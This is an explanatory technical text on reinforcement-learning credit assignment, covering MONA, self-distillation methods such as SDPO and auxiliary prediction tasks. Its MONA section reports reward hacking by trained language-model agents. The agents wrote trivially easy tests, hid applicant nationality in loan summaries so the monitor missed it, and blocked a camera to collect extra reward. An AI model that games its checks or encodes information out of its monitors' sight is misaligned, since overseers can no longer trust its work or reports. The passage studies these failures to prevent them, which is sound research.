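Suppose an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests for correctness, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. The agent could write thorough tests or write one very easy test ten times. In the invented numbers below, γ = 1 and the grade for the tests counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

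| | Thorough tests | One easy test, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted grade for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Share of tests the program passes | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary return from writing the tests | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| MONA's return from writing the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, the 1.00 reward counts only towards writing the program, so the easy tests earn slightly less than the thorough ones. This works even if the grader doesn't notice the exploit, as long as it rates the thorough tests slightly higher.

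MONA does need the grader to score fuller tests above easy ones, though. If both got equal grades, MONA would neither reinforce the easy tests nor train them away. A grader that checked only correctness might even score easy tests higher, because they contain fewer mistakes. In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) put a similar objection to David Lindner, who worked on MONA. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests in the experiments probably also gave higher grades to fuller ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never tried a grader that rewards correctness alone.

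### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

The first experiment followed this example. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on 649 Python problems and evaluated it on another 500. They told it to act as a "bad programmer" because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it. They ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each, with the same rewards.

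With ordinary training, the training reward rose while the score on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. After about 500 training steps, one ordinarily trained agent, asked to write a sorting function, wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, and its function returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function instead. MONA earned a lower training reward but did better on the separate tests, so a trainer who compared only training rewards would have picked the worse agent.

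In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, and whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second language model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

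Agents given ordinary training scored well above 0.4 with almost no penalties. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant, who should be accepted according to the data, the summary presented the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary stressed that the same income left "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities across the test applications sharply reduced the ordinary agents' reward. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

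The penalty does not fully explain the hidden code. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still used the code. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so it rarely tried stating it openly.

The experiment shows that cutting the link prevents the code from developing, but it provides little evidence of how well an agent can learn from approval. The only reward for the summary was the penalty, which stayed close to zero, so MONA barely trained the first step. The agent improved by learning to make better decisions.

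The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box falling in. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data the original team released. Agents trained with ordinary PPO blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. These results confirm the original figures but don't come from a new training run.

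The approval here came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so MONA's success is unsurprising. A more informative result is that agents with the same approval began to block the camera when the researchers let them optimise over more steps. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents that optimised over only one step failed more often, but a moderately longer horizon restored good performance without hacking. A suitable horizon would be hard to find in a real task, where the trainer doesn't know how many steps a hack takes.

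MONA also corrected agents that started out blocking the camera every time. A failure to try the hack can't explain this result, because these agents were already using it.

### Approval must not depend on what happened

One way to improve the forecasts is to observe what follows from a step. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan summaries. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval. The agent still received no reward from its own later steps, but it soon learned to encode nationality in a way that influenced the frozen model's decisions.

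They rank six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task from there | Good steps that only the agent could build on get no credit |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | A step can look more useful than it is |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will pay and rate it highly |
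| Finishes the task and uses the reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

The main language model experiments used the second method. The ranking excludes much of the automatic labelling described earlier. For example, Monte Carlo labels reward a step that sets up a hack whenever the continuations complete the hack.

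A small exception may be possible when an agent operates a computer. In the comments on a blog post also called *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent many silly errors, and Shah considers it safe.

A real overseer would often be a trained model. Heath tested this in the camera puzzle with two classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The second classifier also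 has to recognise hacking, whereas MONA was designed for overseers that can't.

Heath's pilot adds a little evidence, and Shah wrote that the original team had moved on to other work. The results for language models therefore still rest on two tasks, each with two steps and designed to make hacking easy to observe.

### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA doesn't remove the incentive to cheat within a step. In the programming task, some agents wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. A penalty on long programs limited this. An agent can also win approval by telling the overseer what they want to hear.

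Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect and less harmful. The agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer in a single step, and it can't first lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. That limit could be tight for a capable agent, which might do serious damage with one command.

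Filan also raises Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can be wrong about where a step will lead. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of an agent's book because they expect a bestseller, when the finished book would be propaganda. The approval then rewards the start of a harmful long-term plan, even though later rewards aren't credited to that step. Lindner's general answer is that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and that the strategies an agent is likely to happen to find will usually look odd.

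MONA also can't guarantee that the agent has no long-term goals, because it only prevents training from rewarding steps for their later payoff. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, agrees that such a scheme would stop training from gradually reinforcing harmful actions that nobody notices. But an agent may learn to care about the future anyway, because thinking about consequences helps it predict what the overseer will approve.

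### What the agent gives up

The main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why its steps are good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. The agent could explain an unusual step before the overseer scores it, but it could also use explanations to win approval for bad steps.

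Byrnes expects this approach to have a very large disadvantage even for ordinary work. For example, an agent designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. To reward this step properly, the overseer has to recognise that it is more useful than thousands of similar questions, which may require knowing almost as much about the project as the agent does. Requests for information are especially hard to judge because the overseer can't tell whether the agent already knows the answer.

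Shah is more optimistic about simple tasks. If an agent booking a restaurant table opens the menu by mistake and the overseer wrongly approves, the overseer can still approve going back at the next step. The agent wastes a click but makes the booking. No measurements support either view, because the experiments did not compare MONA with ordinary training on realistic tasks where hacking is rare.

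In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead, except where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the trainer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. If the monitor's score is part of the reward in such a case, training on full returns can teach the agent to evade the monitor. The monitor hardly ever penalised the loan agents for using nationality. Their impossibly high scores revealed that they were using it, and swapping the nationalities confirmed this.

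## Turning written feedback into token-level targets

Critics and overseers usually reduce a judgement to a number, which loses most of what a written comment contains. When a program fails, the error message often identifies the fault, the line and the input that caused it. *Self-distillation* uses this text directly. A copy of the policy reads the feedback, and the policy learns to match the copy's predictions.

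### From an error message to a score for each token

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list, or 0 if the list is empty. The policy writes one line, which divides the sum by the length. A test with an empty list then produces the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO that would use this failure as follows:

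1. A copy of the policy receives the task, the error message and an instruction to solve the task correctly. The prompt presents the message as feedback on an earlier attempt, and can also include a successful program from the same group of rollouts.
2. The copy doesn't write a new program. It goes through the failed one and, before each token, computes a probability for every possible next token.
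3. The trainer compares these probabilities with the policy's own at the same point, and moves the policy towards the copy.

The advantage of a candidate token v is the difference in log-probability:

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the task, f is the feedback and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the program so far. At the first token of the function body, the numbers might look like this (they are invented):

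| Next token | Policy | Copy with the error message | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 70% | 20% | −1.25 |
| if | 10% | 65% | +1.87 |
| Anything else | 20% | 15% | −0.29 |

After "return", the policy and the copy would probably agree on most of the line, so the remaining advantages would be close to zero. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can make "if" more likely even when no attempt in the group began with it. It also provides a training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

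The method needs no separate reward model because a language model can already use an error message to change its predictions. The only extra computation is one more pass over existing text, which is much faster than generating it. But the quality of the signal depends on how well the model can use the feedback, and the copy needs to change slowly. When the copy always had the policy's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training eventually diverged. A copy that followed a moving average of the weights reached 49.3%, and one frozen at the start reached 48.8%.

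### Higher scores on familiar problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The model solved 48.8% of them with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs. On science questions and tool-use tasks without written feedback, SDPO instead gave the copy a successful attempt at the same question. The model averaged 70.2% on these tasks with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO.

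Locating the mistake was only part of the benefit, since SDPO still beat GRPO when every token in a program got the program's average advantage. The type of feedback also affected accuracy, which after 60 training steps was 39.9% with error output alone, 42.6% with a successful program alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the original attempt to the copy's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the copy then tended to repeat that attempt. Larger models gained more from SDPO, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with it than with GRPO.

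The programming result is seriously limited because the researchers trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems themselves into two halves and trained on one. The table gives the change in percentage points after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs.

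| Model | SDPO, training problems with unseen tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO therefore learned to solve its training problems, but none of the improvement carried over to other problems. It also produced fewer distinct solutions per problem than GRPO. On the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO even on the training problems after about 160 steps, but the original comparison had stopped at 80.

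On the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO did generalise to new questions from the same field, with average accuracy similar to GRPO's (66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO). But training on any one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other fields by 7 to 17 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. After SDPO training on physics, tool-use accuracy fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though the result varied widely between runs.

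### When a probability ratio is credit

The theoretical case for using these log-ratios as credit comes from Bayes' rule. Let q<sub>1</sub>(v) be the probability that the policy writes token v at some point s, given that the attempt will succeed, and let q<sub>0</sub>(v) be the same probability given that it will fail. Then

$$\log\frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)}=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}\mid s,v)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{success}\mid s)$$

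where logit p = log(p/(1−p)). The last term is the same for every token, so the log-ratio ranks tokens by their chance of success.

Suppose the policy starts a program with "if" 25% of the time and with "return" the other 75%. Programs that start with "if" succeed 80% of the time and those that start with "return" succeed 20% of the time, so the overall success rate is 35%. "If" begins 57% of the successful programs but only 8% of the failed ones, which gives a log-ratio of +2.0. For "return", the shares are 43% and 92%, which give a log-ratio of −0.8. Replacing q<sub>0</sub> with the policy's ordinary probability, as SDPO does, changes the log-ratios but not their order. HCAPO's hindsight ratio relies on the same fact.

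The identity holds only if both probabilities describe the policy's own successes and failures. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompting a model with a hint does not necessarily produce such probabilities.

Programs that divide by zero start with "return" more often than programs in general do, so by Bayes' rule, a divide-by-zero error message makes "return" *more* likely. Training on the ratio of its probability with the message to its probability without it would therefore reinforce the mistake. SDPO makes "return" less likely because its prompt asks for a correct solution after an earlier failure. Its signal therefore depends on how well the model follows this instruction, which Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee.

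A worked solution causes a different problem: it is only one of many ways to succeed, so correct answers that differ from it can be penalized. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of 2z + 3 = 11 with the hint "Subtract 3, then divide by 2; z = 4." A correct answer that opens with "Let's think step by step" can get a negative total because the hint lowers the probability the model assigns to that wording. In their example, about half of the tokens lose score and the total is −2.6.

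Because the copy is given the answer, it is also less likely to predict words like "wait" or "perhaps". The policy therefore learns to write them less often, even though it has to find the answer unaided. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies in which this weakened a policy's ability to correct its own mistakes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports relative accuracy losses of up to 17% for models that reason at length. On the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency. That may be true for short questions, but hard problems can require the checking that the shorter answers leave out.

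Sometimes the content of the hint hardly matters. In OPSD, a related method for mathematics, the copy sees the reference solution. In the original experiments, the copy, but not the policy, also used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the copy's access to the solution and its use of thinking mode separately for Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy on three competitions, with the trained policy's thinking mode off.

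| Copy used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.3% |
| Thinking on, with the right solution | 33.1% |
| Thinking on, with the solution to another problem | 33.2% |
| Thinking on, with no solution | 44.6% |
| Thinking off, with the right solution | 19.5% |

The policy was learning to reason at length even with the mode switched off, and the reference solution contributed nothing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) likewise found that much of the signal came from the prompt around the solution. In its experiments, though, most attempts ended before reaching an answer, so the supplied answer had little chance to matter.

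### Three checks on a token score

Nguyen and colleagues propose three questions to ask before using such a score as credit. They tested a version close to the Bayes formula. For each of gpt-oss-20b's attempts at a mathematics problem, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. A token's score was the difference between its log-probability with the helpful explanation in the prompt and its log-probability with the wrong one.

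To test whether the score tracks success, they averaged it over each attempt and measured how often a correct attempt ranked above a wrong one. This share, called the AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. On the AIME 2025 competition, it was 0.505. A language model that received the same material and judged the attempts directly picked the better one about 94% of the time, so the explanations contained useful information that the token probabilities didn't reflect. One possible reason comes from *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), which cites evidence that finding an error can take explicit reasoning. A copy that only assigns probabilities to existing text cannot do this reasoning.

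When an attempt is scored with feedback written about it, a high score may only mean that the attempt and its description match. To remove this effect, the researchers scored each attempt with feedback on a different attempt at the same problem. In a separate comparison, the AUC was 0.588 with an attempt's own feedback, and 0.512 or 0.416 with feedback on another attempt, depending on the type of feedback. The 0.416 rose to 0.587 when they compared only attempts at the same problem, so neither version was reliable.

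A score's effect depends on how the training loss uses it. Subtracting a baseline can turn a negative score positive, and clipping or weighting can shift the emphasis to other tokens. In one analysis, the 10% of tokens where the policy was least certain accounted for 57% to 71% of the total absolute advantage.

GRPO with the outcome reward alone reached 64.2% on AIME 2025. Five methods that added the token score reached between 24.2% and 33.9%. All five kept the outcome advantage and limited the token score's influence, so keeping the true reward did not prevent a bad token score from harming the policy.

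The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on multiple-choice biology questions. With thinking mode off, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 58.3%, and the AUC was 0.924. With it on, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%, and the AUC was 0.813. Accuracy therefore roughly doubled in both modes. The paper's abstract gives the gains as 26.8–28.0%, but these figures are percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the AUC is a practical first screen. It needs only some finished attempts and their scores, and a result near 0.5 is a good reason not to train. A high AUC is weaker evidence for training. In the biology experiment, the hint was the correct answer, so an attempt that ended with that answer would score well on its last few tokens regardless of its reasoning. Excluding the final answer's tokens would make the test stricter. The two experiments also differed in model, subject, hint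 and training method, and the biology test had only 50 questions and no comparison with GRPO.

### Subtracting what any problem would earn

In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (May 2026) proposed a correction called CREDIT. They show that if the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with Bayes' rule, the log-ratios over a whole answer sum to a measure of how much the answer helps predict the feedback. Generic text can also raise this measure. On one programming problem, the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

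CREDIT keeps the same answer and feedback but puts an unrelated problem x′ in the copy's prompt. A token that is still likely there probably has little to do with the real problem, so CREDIT subtracts part of its log-probability:

$$R_t(v)=A_t(v)-\lambda\log\pi(v\mid x',f,y_{<t})$$

This added about 1% to training time with λ = 0.1 and one unrelated problem per answer. In the same programming example, the corrected score favoured words such as "swap" and "contiguous" and penalised "median", which belonged to a wrong approach.

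On the science and tool-use tasks, CREDIT averaged 67.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 66.0% for SDPO and 58.4% for GRPO. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 68.2%, 63.8% and 54.6%. More than half of CREDIT's lead over SDPO on OLMo came from biology, where the uncertainty was about ±11 points. Larger values of λ gave worse results. The correction favours any wording that would be unusual for another problem, whether or not it is useful for this one.

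### Moving towards the copy itself

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) identifies a flaw in SDPO that remains even when the feedback makes the copy better than the policy. SDPO weights each candidate by a log-ratio, and one very negative log-ratio can dominate the update. The invented example below, with three possible answers, shows the effect of one small step of each kind, to a first approximation.

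| Answer | Reward | Policy | Copy | After an SDPO step | After a DistIL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 65% | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 39.6% | 45.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 34% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The copy is much better than the policy and gives the bad answer a lower probability. But SDPO's step mostly removes the mediocre answer, and much of the freed probability goes to the bad one. The new method, DistIL, weights each candidate by the copy's probability instead:

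$$-\sum_t\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Minimising this loss moves the policy in a straight line towards the copy, so a small step raises the average reward whenever the copy is better on average. The proof assumes that the visited situations stay fixed and that the policy can represent the change. With a fixed copy, repeated SDPO steps would also end at 0.66 in this example, so the flaw matters mainly because the copy changes during training.

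Unlike SDPO, DistIL also passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens. A token gets less credit if it leads to places where the policy predicts the copy's choices poorly. This can identify an early mistake whose consequences appear later. However, the measure of disagreement is also high wherever the copy is uncertain, so DistIL may discourage exploratory steps.

After five hours of training on the four sciences, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, respectively. DistIL and CREDIT both followed SDPO's LiveCodeBench setup, which trains and tests on the same problems, so their programming results don't show whether either method helps on new problems.

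DistIL's mathematics experiment is more informative, because it used 738 very hard problems for training and separate competitions for testing. GRPO learned nothing, since none of its attempts succeeded. DistIL used reference solutions as feedback and scored best in most comparisons. On AIME 2025, it led the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

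### When to use it

If most groups contain both successes and failures, GRPO is the safer choice. Self-distillation is more attractive when every attempt fails but the environment's feedback shows why, especially when the aim is to solve one particular problem, because overfitting to it does no harm. Hübotter and colleagues trained separately on each of nine very hard programming problems and found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases. Sampling from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and continuing a conversation with the error messages added after each attempt succeeded in 35.6%. For most of their hard problems, the copy could not write a correct program at the start even with the feedback, but its token scores still helped.

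For agents, the evidence is mostly discouraging. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four agent benchmarks and three model sizes. Only two had a higher average than GRPO's 49.7. The better one, PCSD, averaged 54.3 and took about 17% longer to train, but it beat GRPO in only six of the twelve settings. Another method reached 60% on household tasks, then fell below 5% for the next several evaluations and finished at 79%. Each method was trained only once per setting, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the instability is consistent with the poor results of self-distillation in the video-editing study.

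A trainer who still wants to try it should choose feedback that describes the fault over feedback that contains the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* ranks hints this way because the policy may memorise a solution instead of learning from it. Giving the copy feedback from a different problem is a useful control. If training works equally well, the improvement does not come from the feedback. The final comparison with GRPO should use new problems, some from another field, and equal training time.

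*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) gives each response from the environment to the copy as a hint and also trains the policy to predict that response.

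## Adding prediction tasks to an agent's training

Researchers trained agents to predict their environment long before language-model agents existed. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from networks that start with random weights and learn video games or simulated robot control from images. Such an agent has to learn both to interpret images and to act, and it learns little about either from a reward that arrives once every few hundred steps.

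An auxiliary task adds a second loss to the one that comes from the reward:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

Both losses train the network's early layers, the *encoder*, which turn each observation into a list of numbers called *features*. Separate output layers use these features to choose actions and make predictions. While every reward is zero, the reward loss provides almost no training signal for the encoder, but prediction errors still train it. When the agent first receives a reward, the features may already indicate whether a door is present, so the policy only has to learn to open it.

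### UNREAL: three extra tasks from the same experience

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, combined three such tasks in an agent called UNREAL. It builds on A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm with a value model. The agent stores its latest 2,000 steps in a memory and minimises

$$L=L_{\text{A3C}}+\lambda_{\text{VR}}L_{\text{VR}}+\lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_c L_Q^{(c)}+\lambda_{\text{RP}}L_{\text{RP}}$$

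where the three added terms stand for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction.

*Pixel control* divides the middle of the screen into a 20-by-20 grid. For each cell, the network uses Q-learning to estimate how much each action would change the cell's pixels over the following steps. In a game with 17 actions, the network makes 6,800 estimates per step. Large changes on the screen often accompany important events, so learning what causes them should give the encoder useful features. The agent never acts on these estimates. If it were rewarded for pixel change, it could collect the reward by spinning on the spot.

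*Reward prediction* takes three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. If only one step in a hundred brings a reward, a network that always predicts zero is right 99% of the time. UNREAL therefore takes half of its examples for this task from steps that bring a reward. This rebalancing would distort a value model, which has to learn how often rewards occur, but it is acceptable here because the reward predictor is used only to train the encoder.

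*Value replay* trains the value model again on stored sequences of experience, without rebalancing them. This lets the value model quickly use features that reward prediction has just improved.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional world with mazes, fruit to collect and games of laser tag. UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C alone, and the medians were 92% and 45%. Only the median more than doubled, although the paper describes the mean that way. UNREAL also needed about a tenth as many steps to reach A3C's best score. Each task improved A3C when added alone, and combining tasks improved it more. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because A3C is an old baseline and the scores come from the best three runs in a search over training settings.

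In a smaller comparison on three maze levels, learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the next change, then reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C alone. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that it made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

Reward prediction is least useful when rewards are rarest, because the agent can't rebalance its training examples until its memory contains a reward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward prediction especially for tasks whose rewards are not sparse. In five environments without images, *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) found that predicting the next observation worked better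 than predicting the reward.

### Predicting the network's own features

A network can avoid predicting every pixel by predicting its own future features. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, introduced a method of this kind called SPR:

1. The encoder turns the current screen into features.
2. A transition model takes these features and the action the agent took, and predicts the next features. It repeats this for up to five steps, using its own predictions as input.
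3. A *target encoder*, which is a copy of the encoder or a moving average of its recent weights, computes features for the screens that actually followed.
4. The loss compares the predicted and actual features after some further processing.

If ŷ is a processed prediction and ỹ its target, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPR}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\hat y_{t+k}\cdot\tilde y_{t+k}}{\|\hat y_{t+k}\|\,\|\tilde y_{t+k}\|}$$

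Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

An encoder can trivially satisfy this objective by giving every screen the same features, which makes the future perfectly predictable, but then the policy can't tell a door from a wall. SPR guards against this *collapse* by treating the targets as fixed in each update, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions.

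Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, identified fixed targets and a fast-learning predictor as the crucial defences. A linear model shows why they work together. Let each row of the matrix Φ hold the features of one state, let P hold the probabilities of moving between states, and let F be the predictor. The prediction error is PΦ − ΦF. If F is always the best predictor for the current features, the remaining error is at right angles to all of them:

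$$\Phi^\top(P\Phi-\Phi F)=0$$

With fixed targets, the encoder's update is this error multiplied by F<sup>⊤</sup>, so it is also at right angles to the current features. The matrix Φ<sup>⊤</sup>Φ, which contains the size of each feature and the overlap between features, therefore stays constant. Features that start out different can't shrink to zero or merge. Real networks only approximate these conditions.

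Schwarzer and colleagues tested SPR on 26 Atari games, giving the agent about two hours of play in each. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

| Version | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.415 | 0.704 |
| Predicting only one step ahead | 0.301 | 0.570 |
| Squared distance in place of cosine similarity | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| Same base agent, without the prediction loss | 0.346 | 0.480 |

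The version with squared distance played almost at random. Squared distance can fall just because the features shrink, while cosine similarity ignores their length. The median score fell to 0.278 when the targets came from the current encoder and were not fixed.

The paper reports a 55% improvement over the previous best median, which was 0.268. But the base agent reached 0.346 without the prediction loss, so about half of that improvement came from other changes. Predicting one step ahead lowered the median but raised the mean. Schwarzer and colleagues consider the median unreliable because a few games determine it.

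When SPR was trained on slightly altered copies of the screens, it worked best with a target encoder that was an exact copy of the current encoder. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that the reward loss also discourages collapse, since the agent needs different features to predict different returns. If so, this protection is probably weakest before the first reward. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) prevents collapse without relying on rewards by adding a loss that pushes apart the features of observations from distant times.

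### What the extra loss can't do

A prediction loss improves the agent's features but does not favour one action over another, so it doesn't make the agent look for the first reward. The better features help only after the first success, when they let the policy learn more from it.

The auxiliary task also uses some of the network's capacity. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* found that prediction helped small networks in particular, even though they have the least capacity to spare. The two losses can conflict in a network of any size, because they may push the same weights in opposite directions.

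Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, propose checking for this at each update. If g is the gradient of the main loss on the shared weights and h is the gradient of the auxiliary loss, the trainer computes

$$\cos(g,h)=\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|}$$

and uses the auxiliary gradient on the shared weights only if the result is zero or more.

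Their example has a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, the gradients are −60 and −40. Both losses fall as θ increases, so the cosine is 1 and the auxiliary task helps. At θ = 5, the gradients are −10 and +10, so the cosine is −1 and the auxiliary task hinders the main one. If the trainer adds the losses, training stops at θ = 5, where the gradients cancel. With the cosine check, the trainer drops the auxiliary loss once θ passes 0, and training continues to the main loss's minimum at θ = 10. An auxiliary loss can therefore change the final policy without changing the reward.

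Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their rule converges to a point where the gradient of the main loss is zero. They don't prove that it gets there faster, and in one of their toy examples it was slower. Estimates of the cosine from small batches are also noisy. In an image-recognition test with unrelated tasks, the rule began to block the harmful task only after about 15,000 steps, although the model eventually performed as well as one trained without that task.

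When rewards are sparse, the reward loss may produce no gradient. Then g is zero and the cosine is undefined, so the check can't be used during the period when the auxiliary task provides most of the training signal. A high cosine isn't necessarily ideal. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) interprets a value of 1 as a sign that the auxiliary task teaches the same features as the main task and adds nothing new.

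Results for these tasks vary widely. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes substantial improvements in some cases and marginal ones in others. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Before adopting an auxiliary loss, it makes sense to compare runs on the actual task with and without it.

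### Which prediction survives distraction

*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compares observation prediction with self-prediction in a linear model. It represents a distraction, such as a video playing behind a robot, as a second process that runs alongside the task and appears in the observations but never affects the reward.

Observation prediction learns the features that best predict the whole next observation. These are the better features to learn if nothing is known about the reward, so Voelcker and colleagues favour observation prediction when it is the only task training the encoder. Self-prediction tends to learn features whose expected next value is a fixed multiple of their current value, especially those that persist. Voelcker and colleagues favour self-prediction as an auxiliary task, where the reward loss also trains the encoder.

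Observation prediction also depends on how the observation presents the state. For example, a brighter background accounts for a larger share of the prediction error, which can change the learned features. A linear change like this leaves the solutions of self-prediction essentially the same. Experiments on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, only partly matched the theory, with surprising deviations in some games.

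A network trained by self-prediction can still be distracted by irrelevant details if they are predictable. Representing fresh random noise doesn't improve self-prediction, because the noise has no predictable future. But a slowly drifting cloud is easy to predict, and the theory gives no reason for the encoder to ignore it. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) addresses these distractions by giving more weight in the prediction loss to the parts of the image that influence the policy. An agent that has never earned a reward would have little basis for setting those weights.

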